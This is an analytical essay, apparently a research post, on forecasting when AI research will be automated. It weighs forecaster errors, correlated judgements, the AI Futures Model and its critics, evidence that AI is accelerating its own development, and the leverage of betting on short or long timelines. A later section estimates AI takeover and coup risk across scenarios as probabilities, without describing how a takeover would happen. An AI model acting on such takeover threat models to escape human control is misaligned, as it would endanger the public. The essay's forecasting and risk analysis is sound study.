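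Other forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, predicted faster progress than occurred but was closer than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later raised this to about 75%.

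### Should today's forecasts move earlier?

If forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, one might correct for this by moving all their dates earlier. Suppose progress is 30% faster than the LEAP experts assumed when they gave a median wait of about 24 years. The wait would shrink to 24/1.3, or about 18 years, and the median would move from 2050 to late 2044.

Some of the spring 2026 forecasts seem too slow. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. Eight hours is only a little more than one doubling from 3.4, so these answers imply that the doubling time would suddenly lengthen to more than two years. Experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, or they may not have compared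 the two answers. November's 50% horizon of about 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about seven hours if the old ratio between the two still holds, so the 2030 forecast is likely to be years too late.

But a single assumption could explain several of the misses in Todd's table, so they are not six separate reasons to correct every forecast. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made the same assumption would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons.

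Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, and if they have already corrected their dates, a reader who moves those dates earlier corrects the same error twice. Todd had changed methods by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. Superforecasters, who had been among the slowest, have since raised their estimates of AI's impact more than experts have, and now expect AGI three years sooner than experts do.

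A longer record gives less support for a general correction to forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were less accurate on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they were 20 percentage points too low. An earlier analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

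It makes sense to move a forecast earlier if it depends on a rate of progress that AI has already exceeded. This reason is weaker for events such as full automation, which also depend on many other things. Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to April 2033 in February 2026, although most of the benchmarks in Todd's table rose faster than expected over that period. The forecasters evidently did not think that better benchmark scores had to mean an earlier date.

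### Why a hundred forecasters may count as two

Combining forecasts works because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes they share do not. Suppose *n* forecasters each estimate a date, their errors have the same variance *v* (the average squared error), and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is:

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

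If *m* forecasters had independent errors, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For 100 forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
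| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is *r*, the effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many people take part. At a correlation of 0.5, nine hundred extra forecasters add almost nothing to the first hundred, while one person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a good deal.

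If 100 independent forecasts each favoured early AI by a Bayes factor of 1.5, their combined factor would be 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 400 quadrillion. If the forecasts overlapped so much that they counted as only two independent ones, the combined factor would be about 1.5² = 2.25. This is slightly less than the 7/3 needed by someone whose credences in early AI range from 0.3 to 0.7 and whose stakes are equal.

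Nobody knows how strongly the errors in AGI forecasts are correlated, because the errors can't be measured until AGI arrives. Forecasters can give dates decades apart that are all too late because they overlooked the same thing, so a wide spread of answers does not show that the correlation is low. Todd's finding that several very different groups erred in the same direction suggests that it is substantial, at least on short-term questions.

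The formula also applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. A thousand runs of one model are easy to produce, but they share the same training and probably most of the same errors. Several models from different developers might add more evidence, though developers train them on much of the same text.

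### Double counting, selection and incentives

Forecasters' errors are correlated partly because they study the same data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo moved his median for that event from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that since METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, they have all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that event a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group's new agreement is largely a response to one organisation's estimate, so it should not count as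 several independent findings.

Anyone who has already taken METR's trend into account can easily count it again when forecasters respond to it. Suppose a person starts with even odds on early AI and applies a Bayes factor of 1.5 for the trend, raising their credence to 60%. They then hear that a panel has moved its forecast earlier and apply another factor of 1.5, raising their credence to 69%. If the panel moved only because of the trend, and would have responded to it in the same way whether AI was coming early or late, the second factor should have been 1. A panel adds evidence when its members know something the person does not, or interpret the trend better.

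Survey results also depend on who takes part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their field. AI Impacts found a bias in the other direction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. A representative survey would therefore probably have given a somewhat earlier date. Surveyors can detect a bias this way only when they know something about the people who did not respond.

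Forecasters' incentives are harder to separate from their knowledge. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Company researchers may own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies. But company researchers may also have used systems that academics have not seen. In Todd's scores, company leaders made smaller errors than forecasters with nothing to sell, which is evidence against dismissing company researchers' forecasts as salesmanship.

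### Agreement among believers and among forecasters

Most people inherit their religion, which limits how much their agreement counts as evidence. If a child in Cairo would have grown up Muslim and a child in Rome Catholic whichever religion was true, their beliefs have a Bayes factor of 1. A billion more beliefs acquired in the same way would still have a combined factor of 1. So although Christianity and Islam each have well over a billion followers, and the largest AI survey described here had 2,778 respondents, the larger number isn't necessarily stronger evidence.

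That leaves a religion's original testimony, since later believers can pass on a report of a miracle but cannot confirm it. Askell's appeal to the large amount of testimony about gods who reward belief therefore depends on how many independent sources there are and how likely people would be to tell such stories if no such god existed. Many cultures have believed in gods, and some had little contact with one another, which makes their testimony more independent than that of people in one congregation. But human psychology might lead people everywhere to imagine gods who reward loyalty, in which case even cultures that never met would share the same error. Their agreement also does not help us choose between the Christian and Muslim gods.

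Forecasters, like religious believers, adopt other people's opinions. Someone who glances at the Metaculus median and enters a similar date adds no more evidence than a child who repeats a parent's religious beliefs. A convert who studied the arguments and left their family's religion may provide better evidence than that forecaster does.

The agreement of forecasters still usually deserves more weight, because they revise their answers as results come in and outsiders can check some of those answers. Todd could show that superforecasters had been too slow, and by roughly how much. Nobody can check predictions about the afterlife this way. This advantage is smaller for AGI than for a benchmark score due next year. Alexander says that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions. The same doubt applies to human forecasters, since a one-off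 event that may be decades away is very unlike the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputations.

Wagers can also make agreement less informative. Pascal advised people who could not believe to act as if they did, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came. A belief acquired this way is a response to the size of the prize, so it is no evidence that the prize exists. The leverage argument could affect forecasts similarly. Someone who has left a degree course because AI might arrive soon, and whose colleagues have done the same, has reasons unrelated to the evidence to keep predicting an early date. Forecasters can reduce this risk by stating their credence in early AI separately from the timeline they act on, and by publishing predictions that could be proved wrong within a year.

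## Mechanistic models as evidence

A trend line shows how fast something grew but not why. A mechanistic model of AI timelines specifies causes, such as how much computing power developers can buy, how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed, and how much AI itself contributes to the research. If those causes are right, the model can show when a trend should speed up or slow down. But most such models take their inputs from the same trends and experts as simpler forecasts, so they may add less evidence than their detail suggests.

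### From a base rate to the computing power of a brain

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors" used almost no evidence about AI itself. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much research people have done and that AGI has not arrived. Each year counts as a trial that could have succeeded. If the chance of success in the first year was *p* and *n* years have since failed, the chance for the next year is:

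1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

Davidson looked at other ambitious research goals and settled on a first-year chance of success of about 1 in 300. After 64 years without success, the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of success within the following 16 years. Measuring trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years gives higher figures. Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

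At 8%, the odds are about 1 to 11.5, so a forecaster who starts there needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11.5 to reach even odds. This starting point does not use benchmark scores, so the forecaster can update on capability trends without counting any evidence twice.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors added a mechanism by estimating how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford that much. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so she counted "effective compute", computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

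AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the idea of using the brain as a yardstick for AI back to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would match humans by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg settled on the late 2020s. The project, which also published *AI 2027*, thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, but Moravec's first date was wrong and it is too early to judge the others.

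Davidson later built a fuller model that included AI's own contribution to research. With his original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the same model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. Anyone who disagrees with the new date can look for the input responsible, which is much harder with a survey median.

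### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues have revised several times since December 2025, simulates a loop. Human researchers, AI systems and computing power for experiments together produce better software. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research. The simulation passes through several milestones:

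- **Automated coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose directions and experiments and to learn from the results, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

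The original version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to whatever horizon full automation might require. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at four months per doubling.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project therefore switched its preferred starting point to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

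time until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Each of the other rows below changes one of these estimates, with time counted from August 2026.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
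| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

Unlike the required time horizon, the required uplift hardly matters, but the current uplift matters a great deal and is hard to measure. The figure of 4 is the average that Anthropic employees reported in an April 2026 survey. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The evidence for the doubling time is also rough. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median for heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey.

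The full model has 33 parameters. Each author gives probability distributions for them, and a computer runs the model many times with values drawn from those distributions. With Brendan Halstead's settings in August, about 70% of the probability for the automated coder fell before January 2030 and nearly 90% before January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Someone who accepts the 60% figure on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the automated coder past January 2030, should put the probability that it arrives before then at 42%.

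### Two parameters that move the result most

One crucial parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, after which the horizon is infinite. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer this kind of "superexponential" curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of every length.

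According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one parameter can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. In a similar check in December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with a plain exponential, which delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. A faster doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030.

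Past data may not settle which curve is right.

| Doubling times | Last ten doublings took | Next ten will take |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter than the one before, with the next taking 4 months | 75 months | 26 months |
| Always 7 months | 70 months | 70 months |

The two curves show almost the same total growth in the past, but one then grows nearly three times as fast as the other. Their shapes differ because the first implies that doubling times shrank from more than 11 months to under five. Recent doublings have been shorter, but a single jump in speed in 2024 would also explain that. If the doubling time then stayed at four months, the next ten doublings would take 40 months. Horizon estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which makes it difficult to tell a smooth curve from a jump.

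The other crucial parameter is how quickly AI's research taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It matters most after AI has taken over the research. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if taste were the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months in the first case and 45 in the second. The modelers were very unsure which case is closer to the truth. In 38% of their simulations, each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17% the doublings sped up at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

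### The criticism of *AI 2027* and the five-year correction

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the code behind the *AI 2027* forecast. titotal argued that the superexponential curve had neither a sound theoretical justification nor support from past data, and that the simulation left out important variables. Lifland had released a revised model shortly before, but titotal thought it dealt with only some of the objections and that most still applied.

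The AI 2027 team replied that its model was the least bad one available and that publishing it had let others find its faults. Some readers partly agreed with both sides. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer had earlier run the same code with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, because it looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the scrutiny but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

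A close fit to past data matters most when a model's parameters are guesses, because that data is then the only check on them. A loose fit is more excusable if the modelers have an independent measurement of the mechanism, but in 2025 nobody had a reliable series of measurements of how much AI sped up AI research.

AI Futures Project later reported more serious problems in its old model, which had implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could automate coding. With median settings, correcting the model moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031.

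| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year |

The group said these improvements to the model had changed its views more than the year's new data had. Anyone who treated the original output as evidence for early AI was therefore relying partly on a programming error. A model's forecast date can move by five years without anything happening in the world, so readers should not treat its output as a measurement.

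### November's surprise

By late 2026 the forecasts had moved back. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's twofold acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues used this to calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Their forecasts were less than three months old, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high in November 2026.

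They kept the model but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. This is a legitimate way to learn from evidence, but in August they had thought the remaining simulations very unlikely. They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
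| Trend in the speed-up from each extra point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much employees say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The first date moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in many of the runs that only had to reach 1.7.

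These dates agree closely, but most of the methods draw on data from one company, and the crucial figure, the acceleration, is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution is a speed-up of only about 1.3, which is much less at odds with the model's prediction.

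### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The forecasts depend on the loop, so it matters whether the loop caused the acceleration. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first step. They support the second only a little, because a doubling of speed rules out the tightest limits from scarce computing power but not limits that appear later. Doubting the first step strengthens the case for the third, because if extra labour did not cause the faster progress, the existing effort must have produced more progress than expected.

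The same data have another explanation. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that change to AI coding assistants, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning a year later.

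METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that Anthropic may also have had more compute for experiments, which would be a third cause. Tadepalli also objects to the model's final stage. People who expect late AI often argue that a superhuman AI researcher would still lack data from fields outside AI research, and evidence about the speed of AI research does not bear on this argument.

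The explanations imply very different futures. If progress has doubled in speed once and stays at that speed, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If feedback keeps doubling the speed every six months, those two years will bring about 22 years' worth. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

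### The 26% estimate as an input

One row of the November table extends a series that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Over 90%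 of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

This evidence is closer to the model's mechanism than a coding benchmark is, since it concerns the work of building AI. However, the investigator and the grader were both versions of the system under study, and may both overrate its role. A constant bias would have little effect on the trend, but if the bias grew as newer models wrote more confident records of their work, automation would seem to rise faster than it did.

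Even with perfect ratings, two points do not determine a curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 99% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it around June 2027. On either curve, the last few percent could be the bottleneck. A company in which Claude leads 99% of the work also still has people supervising it, so it could reach 99% well before there is a superhuman AI researcher.

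### When could a model break a tie?

A model that turns METR's trend into a date adds no evidence for early AI beyond the trend itself. It may still help a person interpret the trend, for instance by showing that their beliefs about chip production and research speed are inconsistent. A model can also bring in new data. In August, AI Futures Project made separate estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, one each from time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence.

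Revenue adds some evidence, because customers who pay for AI judge it by more than its test scores. But the same people chose the thresholds for all three methods. AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. If the errors in the three dates have a correlation of 0.8, the methods provide as much evidence as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent methods.

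Predictions fixed in advance, such as those in *AI 2027*, are better evidence. By August 2026, *AI 2027* had revised its estimate of the actual pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Within that average, AI's contribution to research speed, the variable most important to the mechanism, was much further behind schedule than the other measures, partly because *AI 2027* had lowered its estimate of where it started. Three months later, METR's figures implied that this contribution was five months ahead of schedule. AI may have become much more useful to researchers over the summer, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can yet measure this variable well.

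A proposed mechanism can fail a test even when the overall forecast looks good. In December 2025 Kokotajlo suspected that growth had been faster since 2024 because of a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. He expected this expansion to run into limits as reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute, and thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. Eleven months later METR's horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, with no sign of slowing. This is only modest evidence against his explanation, because he had allowed up to two years for the slowdown, but a trend line without causes can't provide this kind of evidence.

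Backtesting means fitting a model to data up to some past date and comparing its output with what came next. It gives quicker results, but it is a weaker test if the modellers already know what happened. It works best with several rival models, all fitted to the same data and scored on the same later results. METR's simpler model would be a good candidate because it has eight parameters, compared with the larger model's 33. In February it predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. If the larger model cannot beat it on data that neither has used, the 25 extra parameters are not justified.

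The comparison should also include results from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would delay a forecast by 18 months. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is more damaging to the forecasts, because the delay will keep growing if the slower growth continues.

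The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration could provide a clearer test. Suppose feedback would raise the pace from two to four times the old rate within a year, while a one-off gain from reasoning training would leave it at two. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval and its next estimate is equally uncertain, an estimate of four would favour feedback by a Bayes factor of about 10, and an estimate of two would favour the one-off gain by the same factor. Either estimate would be enough for someone who needs a Bayes factor of 7/3 and whose view of early AI depends on which explanation is right.

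After six months, steady feedback would have raised the pace to about 2.8, but that result would favour feedback by a factor of only 1.8, which is not enough. The stronger test takes the full year, until November 2027, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher around then or sooner.

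## What evidence about timing leaves undecided: leverage and the direction of effects

By the end of 2027, METR may have found out whether AI is still speeding up its own development. A researcher choosing between two projects would then have a better-informed credence in early AI, but would still need to know whether each project would do any good if AI came early, and how much. The leverage argument multiplies that credence by the project's effect, and forecasts of dates mostly inform the credence.

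### Forethought's three scenarios

In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill compare leverage in three scenarios that differ in when AI research and development becomes fully automated.

| Full automation by the end of | What Taylor and MacAskill expect |
|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading American companies gets there first, and progress afterwards is very fast. Governments are unprepared, and the AI safety community has more money than it can spend in time. |
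| 2035 | The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. AI at today's level has had almost a decade to spread through the economy. |
| 2045 | China and the United States are equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower, and researchers have had almost 20 more years to prepare. |

They also distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can improve a future in which no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup that relies on AI. Each kind of value is a product:

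value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

value of improving the future = improvement in that value × probability of no takeover

Arguments for betting on short timelines usually consider only how much people can reduce the risk. But someone who can reduce it more in 2027 than in 2035 may still do less good in 2027, if the world they save then is more likely to end up under a dictator.

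To estimate the value of a future without takeover, Taylor and MacAskill assume almost all of that value comes from the chance of a nearly ideal outcome. They treat that outcome as requiring four conditions, and each author estimated the probability of each condition given the previous ones.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
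| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect and bargain successfully | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Taylor and MacAskill also say it is worth 55–90% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, but this range includes an arithmetic error. They give Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four rows multiply to 0.157. Recalculating both authors' products gives a range of 62–75%.

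Nobody measured any of these inputs. Taylor's 76%, for instance, comes from guesses about which country will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining one, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does, and the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup. The total risk is (0.10 × 0.50) + (0.85 × 0.22), or about 24%, which leaves 76%. Taylor calls the numbers in the other three rows "illegible guesses".

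The advantage of 2035 over 2027 depends almost entirely on the rows about values and reflection. If those two rows were the same in both years, the future would be worth only 4–6% more in the 2035 scenario. The authors differ greatly over the chance that people with good values will have power, but this affects the comparison less than it seems to, because a factor that is too low by the same proportion in every scenario cancels out. Their ratios are similar, but this is only weak confirmation, since they worked on the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments.

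Taylor and MacAskill had expected the future to be worth most on long timelines, and they say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily put short timelines first. They consider their numbers less important than the conceptual point that anyone comparing timelines needs to ask what the future will be worth if they succeed.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

Given the estimate of 30–50%, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would meet this condition, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if time is short.

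Taylor and MacAskill are less convinced that funders would have more leverage on short timelines. It takes time to found organisations and train staff, so a large donor may struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the end of 2027. Slower progress after automation might also let funders pay for safety research by AI systems that people can control, a workforce that would be much easier to expand than a human one. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to aim at around 2035. They tentatively suggest 2045 for people who want to improve futures without a takeover, because a takeover is less likely by default on long timelines.

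The note's one useful measured input is the growth rate of the effective altruism community, historically 10–25% a year. At that rate, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight years between the 2027 and 2035 scenarios, and 6- to 56-fold over 18 years. Even a measured growth rate therefore leaves a wide range, and it does not show how much the extra resources would reduce risk. Taylor and MacAskill do not estimate that reduction for any scenario, so they have no figures to compare with their threshold.

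Two people with the same timeline can therefore reasonably choose different bets. Suppose a researcher and a funder both think 2027 and 2035 equally likely, and both value the 2035 future 1.4 times as highly as the 2027 one. The risk-reduction figures below are invented.

| | Risk reduction in 2027 | Risk reduction in 2035 | Leverage in 2027 | Leverage in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 2 points | 1 point | 2 | 1.4 |
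| Funder | 1 point | 1.5 points | 1 | 2.1 |

The researcher should plan for AI arriving in 2027, and the funder should plan for 2035. Evidence that favoured 2027 over 2035 by a Bayes factor above 2.1 would lead the funder to plan for 2027 too. With weaker evidence for early AI, they would still choose different years, without either being mistaken about the dates.

Leverage also changes over time. When Taylor and MacAskill published the note, almost two years remained before the end of 2027. Only about one year remains now, so a person who has just entered the field can do less in that scenario, even though evidence since then has made it more likely.

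Some evidence about timing also bears on leverage. Taylor and MacAskill expect faster progress after automation if timelines are short, partly because AI being easy to improve would make automation come sooner and progress afterwards quicker. So if feedback from AI research caused the acceleration at Anthropic, that acceleration is a reason to expect both an earlier date and a more dangerous transition. The effect on leverage is less clear, because there would be more risk to reduce but less time to reduce it.

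### The case for focusing on short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, agreed that people should spread their credence over many dates but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought people would have more leverage if it came soon. His reasons included that short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous, that people can aim their work more precisely at a world that has changed little, and that they may think more clearly about a concrete, near-term situation.

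Greenblatt also expects work on short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and work on long timelines to be less useful if AI comes early. This could matter more than a difference in leverage. Suppose that work for early AI keeps 60% of its value if AI comes late, that work for late AI keeps 20% if AI comes early, and that leverage is otherwise equal. If *p* is the credence in early AI, work for early AI is better when:

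*p* + 0.6 × (1 − *p*) > 0.2 × *p* + (1 − *p*)

This holds whenever *p* is above one third. A person who thought late AI nearly twice as likely should still work on early AI.

The 60% and 20% are invented, and Greenblatt gave no figures. Historians of the field could look for real ones by checking how much of the safety research from ten years ago is still in use. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree with him, since they expect research on short timelines to build a community that could later turn to other problems. But they also think that postponing work on long timelines sometimes has drawbacks. Delaney makes the same exception for projects such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

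Greenblatt and the Forethought paper disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both recommend that experienced researchers concentrate on short timelines. The objection Greenblatt finds most sympathetic is that much of the effort should go to improving futures in which no takeover occurs, and that this work has more leverage on long timelines. He accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both.

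Delaney weighs similar considerations and leans slightly towards short timelines, recommending the 30th percentile of a person's distribution. On Ord's distribution, that falls between 2031 and 2038. Delaney also argues that people who think catastrophe unlikely should concentrate on fast scenarios. Conversely, someone who thinks catastrophe nearly certain may expect people to survive only in slow scenarios, and could do more good by preparing for those. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore choose different bets even if they agree completely about when AI will arrive.

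### When people will make the decisions that matter

Levin's table for Multiplier weights each period by its share of the important decisions, which Levin calls decision importance. Many of those decisions come after the AI itself. In the figures Levin attributes to Greenblatt, the median date for full automation of AI research is March 2031, but only 40% of decision importance falls before 2033. If decision importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it falls before the end of 2034, almost four years after the median date for automation.

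The gap exists because people will still have important choices to make after AI can do the research, such as how to use its abilities and who should control it. People have already made some earlier choices. New evidence that automation will arrive a year sooner than expected does not necessarily mean that all these decisions will too. The shares are also only one well-informed person's judgement.

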